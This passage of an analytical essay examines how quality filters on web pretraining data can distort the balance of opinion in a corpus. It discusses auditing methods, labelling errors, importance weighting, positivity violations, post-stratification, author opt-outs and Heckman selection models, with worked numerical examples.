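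Comparing pages just above the cutoff with pages just below it is a misleading way to detect an overall bias, although it may seem more precise because the pages are alike in most other ways. Suppose that the share of pages in favour of a proposal rises steadily with the score, from 50% at the bottom of the pool to 80% at the top, and the filter keeps the top tenth. Support averages 78.5% among the kept pages and 63.5% among the discarded ones, a gap of 15 points. But the difference is only 0.3 points between the percentile just above the cutoff and the one just below it, so an auditor who compared only those two would conclude that the filter was neutral.

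The pages near the cutoff show what a small change in strictness would add or remove. In this example, a slightly looser filter would let in pages that are about 77% in favour, so it would barely change the balance of the corpus. Since the score changes gradually, a sudden jump at the cutoff would suggest that something else, such as a second filter, was also separating the pages.

An auditor can test whether the reference set is responsible for a bias by training several classifiers that differ only in their reference sets. Lucy and colleagues did this for four of their filters, changing the positive examples but using the same web pages as negatives. If one classifier favours supporters of a proposal and another does not, the choice of positive examples is probably the reason.

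Some of the difference could be chance, however. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that when classifiers were trained on different random samples of the same reference material, the choice of sample affected the resulting language models' performance more than randomness in training those models did. This effect may be strongest for languages with little reference material. An auditor should therefore retrain each classifier on several samples from its own reference set, and take a difference between reference sets seriously only if it is larger than the differences between samples from the same set.

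Agreement between the classifiers would not rule out bias either, because they may share a bias. Nait Saada and colleagues plotted the embeddings of high-scoring pages for several common reference sets and found that the selected pages all shifted towards the text of standard benchmarks. A shared bias could also come from the negative examples, as the preference for short documents partly did, and changing only the positive examples might not reveal it.

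### What an outsider can do

An outsider who cannot obtain the discarded pages or their scores has to make assumptions about them, and can at least test how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions. A pattern-mixture model is convenient for this because it describes the kept and discarded pages separately and then combines them. If δ is the difference between the share holding a view among discarded pages and the share among kept ones, the share in the pool is

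P(view) = P(view | kept) + δ P(discarded).

With the earlier figures of 80% and 97.9%, the estimate stays at 80% if δ is zero and ranges from 70% to 90% if δ can be as large as 10 points in either direction. The outsider can also start with a conclusion and work out what would make it false. Most of the pool holds the view unless fewer than 49.4% of discarded pages do, so a reader who finds such a low share implausible can accept the conclusion.

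The calculation does not determine δ. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In the *New York Times* poll, Dominitz and Manski considered the possibility that supporters of the trailing candidate, Joe Biden, were less likely to respond. If support for Trump was up to 10 points lower among nonrespondents, the best estimate of his support falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, with an error of about 5 points. Trump's lead therefore depended on an assumption about nonrespondents.

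Audits of similar filters can suggest reasonable values. One of the *QuRating* filters, for example, kept postdoctoral fellows' pages at nearly four times the rate of pages by people who called themselves "mommy". If a filter favoured one side of a debate by the same ratio, 80% support in the corpus would correspond to about 52% in the pool. Nobody has measured such a ratio for viewpoints, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate.

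Researchers can sometimes check their assumptions about missing data against an outside benchmark. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, a survey asked people whether they were in favour and whether they would vote. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents left at least one of the two questions unanswered. Without any assumptions about the missing answers, the share who would turn out and vote yes could be anywhere from 69.4% to 90.4%. Nine models with different assumptions about those answers gave estimates between 74.1% and 89.2%. In the plebiscite, 88.5% of the electorate turned out and voted yes.

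Molenberghs and colleagues note that the models assuming MAR came close to this result, and argue that MAR was a sensible main assumption for the survey. Without the plebiscite, nobody could have known that MAR was better than the alternatives. The case gives little reason to assume MAR for web filters, which discard pages because of how they are written.

A random sample of the crawl from the same months is a better benchmark for a filtered corpus than an opinion poll. The people who write web pages are not a cross-section of the public, so the corpus could differ from a poll even without filtering. Common Crawl is public, so an outsider can draw the sample even if the classifier is secret. The comparison would show the combined effect of every step between the crawl and the corpus, including language detection and deduplication, provided that the developers started from that crawl.

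### Errors in labelling viewpoint

All these comparisons require viewpoint labels for pages outside the corpus, except the worst-case limits and the choice of δ, which require labels only for the kept pages. People or language models will mislabel some pages, and the effect of these mistakes depends on whether they are equally common among kept and discarded pages.

Labelling errors make a bias look smaller if the error rates are the same for kept and discarded pages. In the example of 1,000 pages, 82% of the kept pages and 54% of the discarded ones are in favour, a gap of 28 points. If a labeller is right 80% of the time about pages on either side, the measured shares are 69% and 52%, a gap of 17 points. Under the same condition, the gap would also shrink if the labeller made more mistakes about one political side than the other. The labelling models that Ceron and colleagues tested, which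 missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, would have this effect if their errors did not depend on the quality score.

Unequal error rates can make a neutral filter look biased. Suppose that 60% of both kept and discarded pages are in favour. The labeller classifies 95% of pages correctly, except that it recognises only 70% of the supporting pages among those discarded, perhaps because more of them are written informally and it misreads sarcasm or dialect. The measured share in favour is then 59% among kept pages and 44% among discarded ones. Errors in the opposite direction could hide a real gap of similar size.

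This pattern is plausible because toxicity classifiers often show racial and linguistic bias, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and a viewpoint classifier might too. High average accuracy would not rule it out. For example, Lucy and colleagues estimate that their country labels were correct for 91% of websites, but this average does not show whether the errors are concentrated among low-scoring pages. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because it would reduce only random sampling error, which is all that the 3-point margin for 1,000 discarded pages covers.

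The auditor can correct for these errors by having careful readers, who do not know the scores, check some of the labels separately among kept and discarded pages. Let a be the proportion of supporting pages that the labeller identifies correctly and b the proportion of opposing pages. The true share in favour is then

(measured share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

For the discarded pages in the example, this is (0.44 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 60%. Using the labeller's accuracy on kept pages for both groups would give 43% for the discarded pages and preserve the false bias. The readers may also disagree about irony, or about whether a page takes a side. No formula can correct a mistake that they all make.

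## What can importance weights recover?

A developer who knows how a filter skewed a corpus might try to correct the bias by giving some of the remaining pages more weight. If the filter keeps one in ten pages of some kind, each page it keeps can count as ten. Survey statisticians have weighted samples this way since *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) presented an estimator for samples whose members have unequal chances of selection.

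Write π_i for the retention probability of page i, and let I_i be 1 if the filter keeps the page and 0 if it does not. Let y_i be any number that describes the page, such as 1 if it favours a proposal and 0 if it does not. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the pool's total is

T̂ = Σ I_i y_i / π_i,

where the sum runs over the whole pool, though discarded pages add nothing to it. The average value of I_i is π_i, so the two cancel:

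E[T̂] = Σ π_i y_i / π_i = Σ y_i.

The weighted total is therefore right on average, whatever y measures. It estimates the size of the pool if y_i is 1 for every page, and the total loss over the pool if y_i is a model's loss on page i. So a developer could train on the filtered corpus, multiply each page's loss by 1/π_i, and on average optimize the same objective as when training on the unfiltered pool.

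The cancellation works only if π_i is known for every kept page and is above zero for every page in the pool, a condition called positivity. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (De Waal and Scholtus, 2023) gives the same two conditions for surveys. Training also needs a stated target distribution, because the weights restore the pool's distribution and someone has to decide that it is worth restoring. The general importance weight is p_target(x) / p_corpus(x), which equals 1/π_i up to a constant when the target is the pool.

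In the earlier example, a filter kept 180 of 600 pages in favour of a proposal and 40 of 400 against, which raised support from 60% to 82%. If we weight each page by the inverse of the rate at which the filter kept pages on its side, 1/0.3 for and 1/0.1 against, the 180 pages count as 600 and the 40 count as 400, so support returns to 60%. The result is sensitive to errors in these rates. If we estimated the second rate at 15% instead of 10%, the 40 pages would count as only 267 and support would come out at 69%.

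Unequal weights also make an estimate noisier, since fewer pages carry more of the total. The effective sample size expresses the loss as the size of a simple random sample with the same precision, as *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) explains. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Here the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 2,000 for the supporting pages and 4,000 for the opposing ones, so n_eff is 1,000² / 6,000, or about 167. The 220 pages are about as informative as 167 equally weighted ones. The standard error of the 60% estimate is 3.8 percentage points, much smaller than the 22-point error that the weights remove.

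*weightflow* (2026), which describes software for survey weighting, pairs this measure with an R-indicator, equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the retention probabilities. Values near 1 are supposed to indicate a representative sample. The example scores 0.80. With retention rates of 3% and 1%, it would score 0.98, although the corpus would be just as lopsided. The indicator is therefore a poor guide to how representative a corpus is after strict filtering.

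The 60% comes from an earlier count, not from the weights. To know that the filter kept 30% of one side and 10% of the other, somebody must already have counted both sides in the pool, or in a sample of it. The weights add this information to the corpus so that a model can learn from it.

### Pages with no chance of survival

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways the condition can fail. In a stochastic violation, a kind of unit had some chance of selection but happens not to appear in the sample, and a larger sample may fix the problem. In a deterministic violation, it had no chance, or almost none, and more data will not help. The data alone may not show which has happened. In their example from medicine, all 15 people with a certain combination of traits received a treatment. Perhaps nobody like them could have gone without it, or perhaps each had a 1%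 chance of doing so. For a web filter, we can tell which kind of violation occurred by reading the code.

The same corpus of 180 pages in favour and 40 against could also result from a filter that keeps 40% of formal opposing pages and no informal ones, if 100 of the 400 opposing pages are formal and 300 are informal. The correct weight for a surviving opposing page is then 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the weighted totals are 600 in favour and 100 against. Weighted support is 86%, which is further from the true 60% than the unweighted 82%.

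The 86% is correct for a smaller pool, the 700 pages that could have passed the filter. The unweighted figure was closer to the truth only because the filter kept a higher share of formal opposing pages than of formal supporting pages, which offset a little of the bias.

The problem doesn't show up in the effective sample size, which is 218 out of 220, much better than the 167 in the version where the weights worked. A more useful check is to add up the weights, which should total roughly the number of pages in the pool. Here they total 700 instead of 1,000.

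The developer could restore the opposing total to 400 by giving each of the 40 formal pages a weight of 10. Support returns to 60%, but each formal page now stands in for 2.5 formal pages and 7.5 informal ones. Suppose the formal pages argue that the proposal is unlawful, while the informal ones describe how it would hurt the writer's family. A model trained on the weighted corpus could learn the share of pages that oppose the proposal, even though the most common reason for opposing it is missing from the corpus.

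It would also go wrong on informal prompts. If 200 of the pool's 500 informal pages (40%) are in favour, and the filter keeps 60 of those and none of the other 300, then every informal page in the corpus is in favour, and no set of weights can bring that share back down to 40%.

Zivich and colleagues list three responses to a deterministic violation. The analyst can redefine the target, which here means reporting 86% as the level of support among pages the filter could have kept. The analyst can instead report a range, which here is 60% to 90% support in the pool, because the 300 lost pages could all have been opposed or all in favor. Or the analyst can extrapolate with a model and accept the answer only as far as the model's assumptions hold.

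A language model still extrapolates to the pages the filter removed. It may have learned informal writing from other topics and the case against the proposal from formal pages, and it might combine them convincingly. This could restore the tone of the lost pages, but it is unlikely to restore arguments that appeared only there.

Medical trials have the same problem when they admit patients by a cutoff. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, consider HIV trials that admit only people whose CD4 cell count, a measure of immune health, is below (or above) a set level, although doctors want to know how a drug would work for everyone. Even knowing the drug's effect perfectly on one side of the cutoff would not determine its effect on the other, because many different curves fit the same trial. They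 fill the gap with a mathematical model built on outside information. For a filtered corpus, the obvious outside information is a sample of the discarded pages.

### GPT-3's lottery and the hard threshold

GPT-3's filter gave every page some chance of being kept. A page with score s survived with probability (2 − s)^−9, so weighting it by (2 − s)^9 undoes the selection. According to the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI set the Pareto parameter to 9 to match the scores the classifier gave to WebText.

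*The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with a parameter of 3 and reports that this kept 24% of its Common Crawl text, whereas a parameter of 9 would have kept 6%.

| Classifier score | Retention probability, GPT-3 | Weight, GPT-3 | Weight, the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 512 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 38 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 42% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

These weights depend only on the scores of the pages that survived. A developer could let anyone undo this step of the selection by publishing those scores with the kept pages, without releasing any of the discarded text. OpenAI did not publish them. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) notes that none of GPT-3's data or models was public, and its experiments use a substitute classifier. Approximate scores are risky because an error of 0.1 at the bottom of the scale changes the weight from 512 to 323.

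Even exact weights would give imprecise estimates, because the weights are largest for low-scoring pages and, as Lucy and colleagues observed, classifiers of this kind give most Common Crawl pages low scores. In a hypothetical pool of a million pages, where 900,000 score 0 and 100,000 score 0.9, GPT-3's rule would keep about 1,760 of the low-scoring pages and 42,400 of the high-scoring ones. The low-scoring pages would make up 4% of this corpus but receive 90% of the total weight, so the effective sample size would be about 2,200 out of 44,200. The Pile's rule would keep about 188,000 pages from the same pool, with an effective sample size of 136,000.

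Statisticians often cap extreme weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a study of weighting in medical research, finds that mild capping can greatly reduce noise but aggressive capping usually introduces bias. In the pool of a million pages, a cap of 50 would raise GPT-3's effective sample size to about 7,600, but it would also cut the low-scoring pages' share of the weighted corpus from 90% to 47%, undoing about half of the correction.

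Importance weights cannot correct the bias from a hard threshold. Every page above the cutoff has a retention probability of 1, and therefore a weight of 1. Pages below it have a retention probability of 0, so their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. Horvitz-Thompson weighting therefore leaves the filtered corpus unchanged. The effective sample size equals the number of pages kept, which looks ideal. The problem shows up only in the sum of the weights, which is a tenth of the pool size if the filter keeps the top 10%.

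Even if the filter has a hard threshold, we can use one average rate for a whole group, as in the weights of 1/0.3 and 1/0.1. But this assumes that the survivors in each group resemble the pages below the cutoff, and the formal and informal pages show what can happen when they don't.

Earlier steps in a pipeline also impose thresholds. In *Olmo 3*'s pipeline, rule-based steps remove 76% of the pool and an English-language filter removes another 2.5%. One rule drops any document with fewer than five sentences, so a short opinion on its own page has no chance of being included, however well written it is. Even if the final step selected documents by lottery, weights could at best restore the 21.5% of the pool that reached it.

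Developers who want to be able to correct a corpus later could select pages with a less strict random draw. For *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues drew pages with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the quality rating, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how strict the selection is. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes a hard threshold. At their preferred setting of τ = 2, a page two standard deviations above the average rating is only about seven times as likely to come up in a single draw as one two standard deviations below, so modest weights could undo the selection.

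### Weighting by domain

Outsiders rarely know each page's retention probability, but they can often count how many pages of each kind the pool contains. Survey researchers use census figures in a similar way in post-stratification. They sort people into groups called strata and give everyone in a stratum the same weight. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) defines this weight as the stratum's share of the population divided by its share of the survey. Outsiders could likewise sort web pages into strata by topic, format or type of site.

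The method can work very well. In the earlier example of articles and comment threads, the pool has 550 articles, of which 450 are in favour, and 450 threads, of which 150 are in favour. Suppose the filter keeps 40% of the articles and, unlike before, 10% of the threads. The corpus then has 195 pages in favour and 70 against, or 74% support. Post-stratification gives each article a weight of 2.5 and each thread a weight of 10, which returns support to exactly 60%. This requires knowing how many pages of each format the pool held, but not what opinions the discarded pages expressed.

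*Kpop* (2021) gives two conditions for reweighting to correct the bias. Within each stratum, people who respond must have the same distribution of opinions as those who do not, and people in every stratum must have some chance of responding. The articles and threads satisfy the first condition because the filter's selection within each format does not depend on opinion. If the filter kept no threads, the second condition would fail.

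Sorting by type of site can fail the first condition. In the earlier example of news sites and forums, the weights are 4 for news pages and 5 for forum pages, and weighted support is 81%, the same figure as under the MAR explanation. But if the MNAR explanation is true, support in the pool was 60%. In that case, the weights correct the small imbalance between news and forums but not the large one within each type of site.

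Real quality filters do much of their selecting within domains, so random pages with DCLM's mix of topics and formats reproduced only 35% of its gain in accuracy. In *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues kept each source, such as Wikipedia, books or computer code, at its original share of the data, which has the same effect as post-stratifying by source. But ratings varied widely within every source, and every source contributed to the top 5% for educational value, so selection continued within sources.

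Finer strata would account for more of the selection but leave fewer pages in each. In a sample of Common Crawl with 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 14.7 million web domains with at most 1,000 pages each. A filter that kept 2% of such a domain would leave at most 20 pages, and often none. The analyst must then merge strata and again assume that the merged pages are alike.

According to *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007), weighting assumes that selection within each cell works like simple random sampling. *Comment* (2007), a published response to that article, says the hardest problem is knowing every variable that affects selection, because analysts can only hypothesise about which variables affect survey nonresponse.

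Unlike in most missing-data problems, at least the developer knows the variable that determines what is removed, which is the filter's score. With a hard threshold, strata based on the score are either full or empty. Selection within each stratum is therefore unrelated to viewpoint, but the empty strata violate positivity. Broad domains usually satisfy positivity, but selection within them may be related to viewpoint. Post-stratification succeeds only if the analyst can find strata that contain survivors and in which the score is unrelated to viewpoint. Selection on unrecorded causes requires another method, such as a Heckman selection model.

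Weights can also be estimated from the words in each document rather than from strata. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, note that estimating importance weights for whole texts is often statistically intractable. Their method, DSIR, counts words and pairs of adjacent words, groups the counts into 10,000 buckets, and estimates how common each bucket is in the target data and in the raw data. A document's weight is its estimated probability under the target data divided by its estimated probability under the raw data, and DSIR samples documents in proportion to their weights.

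The method can choose 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on a single machine, but it can match only what the counts capture. "Anyone who thinks the plan will save money is dreaming" contains every word pair in "the plan will save money" but rejects the claim. Weights based on such counts could therefore reproduce the vocabulary of a debate without the balance between its sides.

### What should the weights aim at?

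Developers already choose targets, usually to improve performance. Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the target for their general-purpose models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and, by default, keeps the top 10% of the text.

The best training data depends heavily on the test. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix of topics and formats for MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the result favoured science, history and academic writing. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it favoured hobbies, fashion and tutorials. Xie and colleagues selected data for one task and tested on another. The worst pairings lowered scores by 6% on average, and by 30% for a task of recognising extremely partisan news.

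Benchmarks give no guidance on how opinions should be distributed. The raw crawl is the most convenient target because anyone can sample it, but it represents pages rather than people. Suppose one campaign group published 300 of the 600 pages in favour of the proposal, and every other page had a different author. Support is 60% by page but only 43% by author (301 of 701). If supporting pages are also twice as long as opposing ones, support is 75% by token. Training averages the loss over tokens, so a model trained on the unfiltered pool would learn a level of support closer to 75%. Wettig and colleagues add that factors such as internet access already heavily skew web data.

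Weighting text to match the population that speaks a language would come closer to counting people, but many speakers publish nothing online, and a filter may have removed most of what the others wrote. Raising the share of African American Language in FineWeb-Edu to its level in RedPajama-v2 would take a weight of 200, by Deas and colleagues' count. Raising it to 5%, an illustrative figure, would take a weight of about 5,600. These weights would go to the few documents that passed a test of educational value, and those documents may be poor examples of how people use the dialect.

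A survey could supply a target for one question. If half of the public supports the proposal, each of the 40 opposing pages needs 4.5 times the weight of a supporting page, and the effective sample size falls to 131. But a corpus touches on thousands of questions, and weights that correct the balance on one can distort it on another. Methods such as raking adjust the weights until the weighted corpus matches many known totals at once. De Waal and Scholtus caution that when some people do not respond, the success of such methods can depend crucially on the choice of model. A survey also supplies only percentages, not the arguments that each side's pages should contain. The developer would still have to decide which public to survey, and how often.

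The remaining option is to choose the target according to explicit values, such as equal space for each side of a dispute or more weight for accurate claims. Tice and colleagues took a step in this direction by adding stories of well-behaved AI systems. Equal space seems fair for a dispute about taxes but absurd for one about whether the Earth is flat, so somebody has to decide which disputes are open. That decision is contentious, but other people can see it and argue with it.

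Wettig and colleagues describe what counts as a fair pretraining distribution as "up for debate", and statistics will not settle it. The crawl is the best baseline for measuring a filter's effect because the filter selected from it, but that does not make it a good model of what people think or of what a language model ought to learn.

### Is filtering a design choice?

Some developers would reject reweighting because they never set out to describe the web and so, in their view, have no missing data to restore. Nait Saada and colleagues call the quality filter a "distribution-shaping operator", meaning a tool for producing text that models learn from efficiently. Weights that restored the crawl's original distribution would undo that shaping.

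The bias from a pretraining filter may be correctable even though the filter removes documents deliberately. De Waal and Scholtus point out that a sample survey is also "missingness by design", since statisticians deliberately leave out most of the population. The statisticians can correct for this because they know each person's chance of selection.

A filter designed to select for one property also selects for others that nobody chose. DCLM picked its reference set by comparing benchmark scores, which do not measure the balance of opinion. The classifier's preference for short documents was accidental. Nait Saada and colleagues also show that the filtered corpus amounts to the reference distribution with everything below the cutoff removed and the rest weighted by 1/r(x), so material just above the cutoff gains the most. Developers are unlikely to have wanted the resulting mix of opinions.

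Weights can correct a filter's side effect while keeping what the developer designed it to do. In the 600/400 example, weights of 0.73 for supporting pages and 2.2 for opposing ones would restore the supporting share to 60% and leave the total weight at 220. The corpus would stay as small as the developer wanted, and the filtered mix of styles on each side would not change.

The objection is more convincing where viewpoint and accuracy are correlated. If most pages on one side of a medical question make false claims, restoring that side's share of the crawl would restore the falsehoods, and a developer may have good reason to refuse. But the filter has to distinguish accurate pages from inaccurate ones, and Gururangan and colleagues' copy of GPT-3's classifier showed no sign of doing so. A developer also has to measure a shift before defending it as a choice. The objection does show that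 a developer needs a reason to use the crawl as the target, but using whatever mix a classifier produces needs a reason too.

### Authors who want to be left out

Some text is missing because its authors do not want developers to use it. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and writers can ask for the removal of their work. The text then has a retention probability of zero, and a correction that treats it like any other missing group can override those requests.

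Suppose that half of the opposing authors in the 600/400 example withdraw, including half of those whose pages had survived the filter. The corpus now has 180 pages in favour and 20 against. A developer could restore 60% support by giving each page in favour a weight of 10/3 and each page against a weight of 20, which lowers the effective sample size to 100. This keeps the absent authors' text out of training but uses the remaining opponents' pages to represent them. An author who objects only to the copying might welcome that, but one who wants no part in the model might not.

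The developer could instead remove the withdrawn pages from the target as well. The target would then have 600 pages in favour and 200 against, and the opposing pages would keep their weight of 10, so support would be 75%. This fully respects the refusal, but the model would underestimate the opposition. If newspapers withdraw more often than campaign groups, for example, the remaining text would tilt towards campaigners' views on every question they write about.

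The choice matters most for small communities. If nearly all the speakers of a dialect decline to have their writing used, weighting the few who agreed heavily would train the model to imitate them as if they represented everyone who speaks it. Members may reasonably prefer that their dialect be left out. Developers could avoid some of the guesswork by asking authors who withdraw whether they mind other people's writing being used to represent theirs.

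## Can a Heckman selection model correct what weights cannot?

Importance weights can correct only for recorded causes of selection. Labour economists face this limit when they study wages, because they observe pay only for people who have jobs. If an unmeasured ability makes people both more likely to work and better paid, reweighting the workers by age and education will not show what everyone else would earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, offered a simple estimator for such cases and applied it to women's labour supply.

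The estimator replaces the missing records with an assumption about how the unrecorded causes are distributed. An auditor with viewpoint labels for the kept pages and some metadata for the rest could use it to estimate the average viewpoint of the whole pool.

### Two equations and a correlation

The model has one equation for selection and one for the outcome:

- A page survives the filter if w·γ + u > 0.
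- Its viewpoint score is y = x·β + ε, which the auditor sees only if the page survives.

The score y might run from strong opposition to strong support. The recorded properties in w affect selection, those in x are related to viewpoint, and γ and β are coefficients to estimate. The error u stands for every unrecorded influence on selection, and ε for every unrecorded influence on viewpoint. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ.

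If ρ is zero, the recorded properties explain any link between selection and viewpoint, and the discarded text is missing at random (MAR). If ρ is positive, kept pages tend to have higher viewpoint scores than their records predict. Their average is

E[y | kept] = x·β + ρσλ, where λ = φ(w·γ) / Φ(w·γ).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, so Φ(w·γ) is the retention probability. λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average value of u among kept pages with a given record. It is large when the filter keeps few of the pages with that record and close to zero when it keeps nearly all of them.

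Heckman's estimator has two steps. The auditor first fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to every page in the pool, which gives each page a retention probability and a λ. The auditor then regresses the viewpoint scores of the kept pages on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β without the selection bias. To estimate the pool's average score, the auditor applies β to every page, leaving out the λ term. A maximum-likelihood method fits both equations at once and is more precise. However, *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) reports that in 1976 it cost $700 to run, compared with $15 for the two steps.

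Suppose a filter keeps 10% of pages, ρ is 0.6, and the auditor has no useful records, so w·γ is the same for every page. A tenth of a normal distribution lies above 1.28, so w·γ is −1.28. The curve's height at that point is 0.1755, so λ is 0.1755/0.1, or 1.755. The average viewpoint score among the kept pages is therefore 0.6 × 1.755, or about 1.05 standard deviations too high. If the pool splits evenly between the two sides of a question, about 90% of the kept pages are on the favoured side. At the 2.1% retention rate of the standard filters described earlier, the excess would be 1.44 standard deviations.

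A weaker correlation can still cause a large bias. In the example of 600 pages in favour and 400 against, the rise in support from 60% to 82% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, if an underlying normal score determines each page's stance.

### Why the model needs an instrument

An auditor who finds that the kept pages average 1.05 cannot tell how much of this the filter caused without knowing the pool's average. The pool could average 0 with a ρ of 0.6, 0.53 with a ρ of 0.3, or 1.05 with a ρ of 0. Mai and Wu mention earlier research that tries a range of values for ρ and reports the resulting range of estimates.

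To estimate ρ, the auditor needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether the filter keeps a page but is otherwise unrelated to viewpoint. Toomet and Henningsen note that these two requirements tend to contradict each other, so good instruments are rare.

Suppose a developer splits the pool in half at random and keeps 10% of one half and 50% of the other. The two halves had the same average viewpoint before filtering, so any difference between their kept pages comes from selection. The table shows how many standard deviations the kept pages' average viewpoint score is above the pool's. The third column uses the normal model with a ρ of 0.6. The last column is calculated instead by having a page's expected viewpoint score rise linearly with its rank in the filter's ordering.

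| Share of pages kept | λ | Excess, normal model | Excess, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pool's true average is 0 and the normal model holds, the auditor sees averages of 1.05 and 0.48 in the two halves. The average falls by 0.6 for each unit that λ falls. Extrapolating to λ = 0, where the filter keeps everything, gives an average of 0, the true value.

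If viewpoint really rises in equal steps, the auditor sees 1.05 and 0.58, and the same calculation gives about 0.2, which removes roughly four-fifths of the bias. With retention rates of 10% and 20%, the calculation gives about 0.5, so half the bias remains. Even with a perfect instrument, then, the answer depends on the assumed distribution unless the filter keeps nearly everything in one of the groups.

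The dependence is much worse without an instrument. Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases with a true ρ of −0.7. With an instrument, the model's estimate was −0.54 with a standard error of 0.15. Without one, the estimate was −0.13, and its standard error of 0.73 made it compatible with almost any correlation.

The model produces an estimate in the second case only because λ is a curved function of the recorded properties, while the outcome equation is a straight line. The assumption of normal errors determines the exact curve. Mai and Wu point out that λ is also nearly straight over a wide range, so the regression can barely separate its effect from those of the other variables, a problem called collinearity. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies and concluded that where collinearity is a problem, ordinary regression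 on the selected sample, with no correction for selection, is the most robust of the simple methods.

Many researchers use the model without an instrument anyway. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, found that only 54 of 165 relevant papers in leading journals of strategy and organisation theory claimed to have a valid one. In their simulations, ordinary regression performed better than the Heckman method when there was no valid instrument and the errors were not normal. They also say that a large sample often does not solve the problem, because real data are lumpy and asymmetric. Viewpoints on a polarised question would be lumpy and asymmetric too, with most pages strongly for or strongly against.

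A wide range of retention probabilities can partly make up for the lack of an instrument. When Toomet and Henningsen widened the range of their selection variable tenfold, so that selection was almost certain at one end and almost impossible at the other, the estimate was −0.77 with a standard error of 0.09. Cases that are almost always selected have almost no selection bias, so the model can use them to help correct the estimate for the rest. But a filter that keeps 2% of a crawl is unlikely to keep nearly all of any group that an outsider could identify from metadata.

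### Howe's comparison with importance weights

Howe compared the Heckman model with importance weights in the simulations described earlier, in which neural networks were overconfident where selection had left little data. Each run had 2,000 data points, half of them selected, and Howe repeated each setting eight times. The outcome was a wavy function of one input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% to 5% as the input rose. Selection also depended on a hidden variable, whose correlation with the noise was ρ. In half of the settings, it depended on an instrument as well.

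The table gives results for ρ = 0.9 and inputs with at most a 30% chance of selection. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them, and the last column is the average error of the central prediction.

| Method | Instrument | Coverage (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4 | 0.441 |
| Importance weights | Yes | 43.1 | 0.678 |
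| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9 | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3 | 0.778 |
| Heckman, maximum likelihood | No | 84.7 | 0.582 |

With an instrument, the two-step method almost eliminated the error. Without one, its intervals contained 40.3% of outcomes, compared with 28.8% for uncorrected networks on the same data, and its predictions were off by more than the standard deviation of the noise. The 84.7% for maximum likelihood is misleading because the predictions of its five networks varied so much that their combined intervals contained most outcomes, even though the central prediction was badly wrong.

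Importance weights did worse than no correction because they gave the most influence to points that had been unlikely to survive. Those points had usually survived because their hidden variable was unusually high, so their noise was the most skewed.

Howe calculated the weights from the exact probability of selection given the input and the instrument, but left out the hidden variable. An outsider who knows a page's address and date but not how it is written is in the same position. A developer has the full text and the classifier's score, so nothing that affects selection is hidden. Weights based on the score would therefore work under a rule like GPT-3's, but not under a hard threshold, where every retention probability is 0 or 1 once the score is known. Including the hidden variable in Howe's simulation would also make every probability 0 or 1, because the input, the instrument and the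 hidden variable together determine selection.

Howe also removed half the rows from real datasets on California house prices and wine quality, using a known rule that included an instrument. In regions that lost many rows, the two-step method's intervals were better calibrated than those of any other method without access to the removed rows. This supports the method under favourable conditions, since the removal rule followed the structure the Heckman model assumes.

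A flexible neural network can also make the selection effect hard to detect. When Howe fitted both equations at once without a special training schedule, the outcome network fitted variation that the correction should have explained, and the estimate of ρ fell to 0.16, although the true value was 0.8. An auditor who predicted viewpoint from detailed text embeddings could have the same problem.

On real data without an instrument, the method often fails visibly. Howe applied it to published AI benchmark results, which are incomplete because researchers choose which tests to report. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached 1 or −1.

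### Looking for an instrument in a web crawl

To apply the model to a corpus, an auditor needs information about both the kept and the discarded pages. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), a review of the same problem in genetics, lists this among the method's requirements. A filtered corpus contains only the kept pages, but an outsider who can match it to the public crawl would at least have the addresses, dates and lengths of the discarded ones. Finding an instrument among these records is harder.

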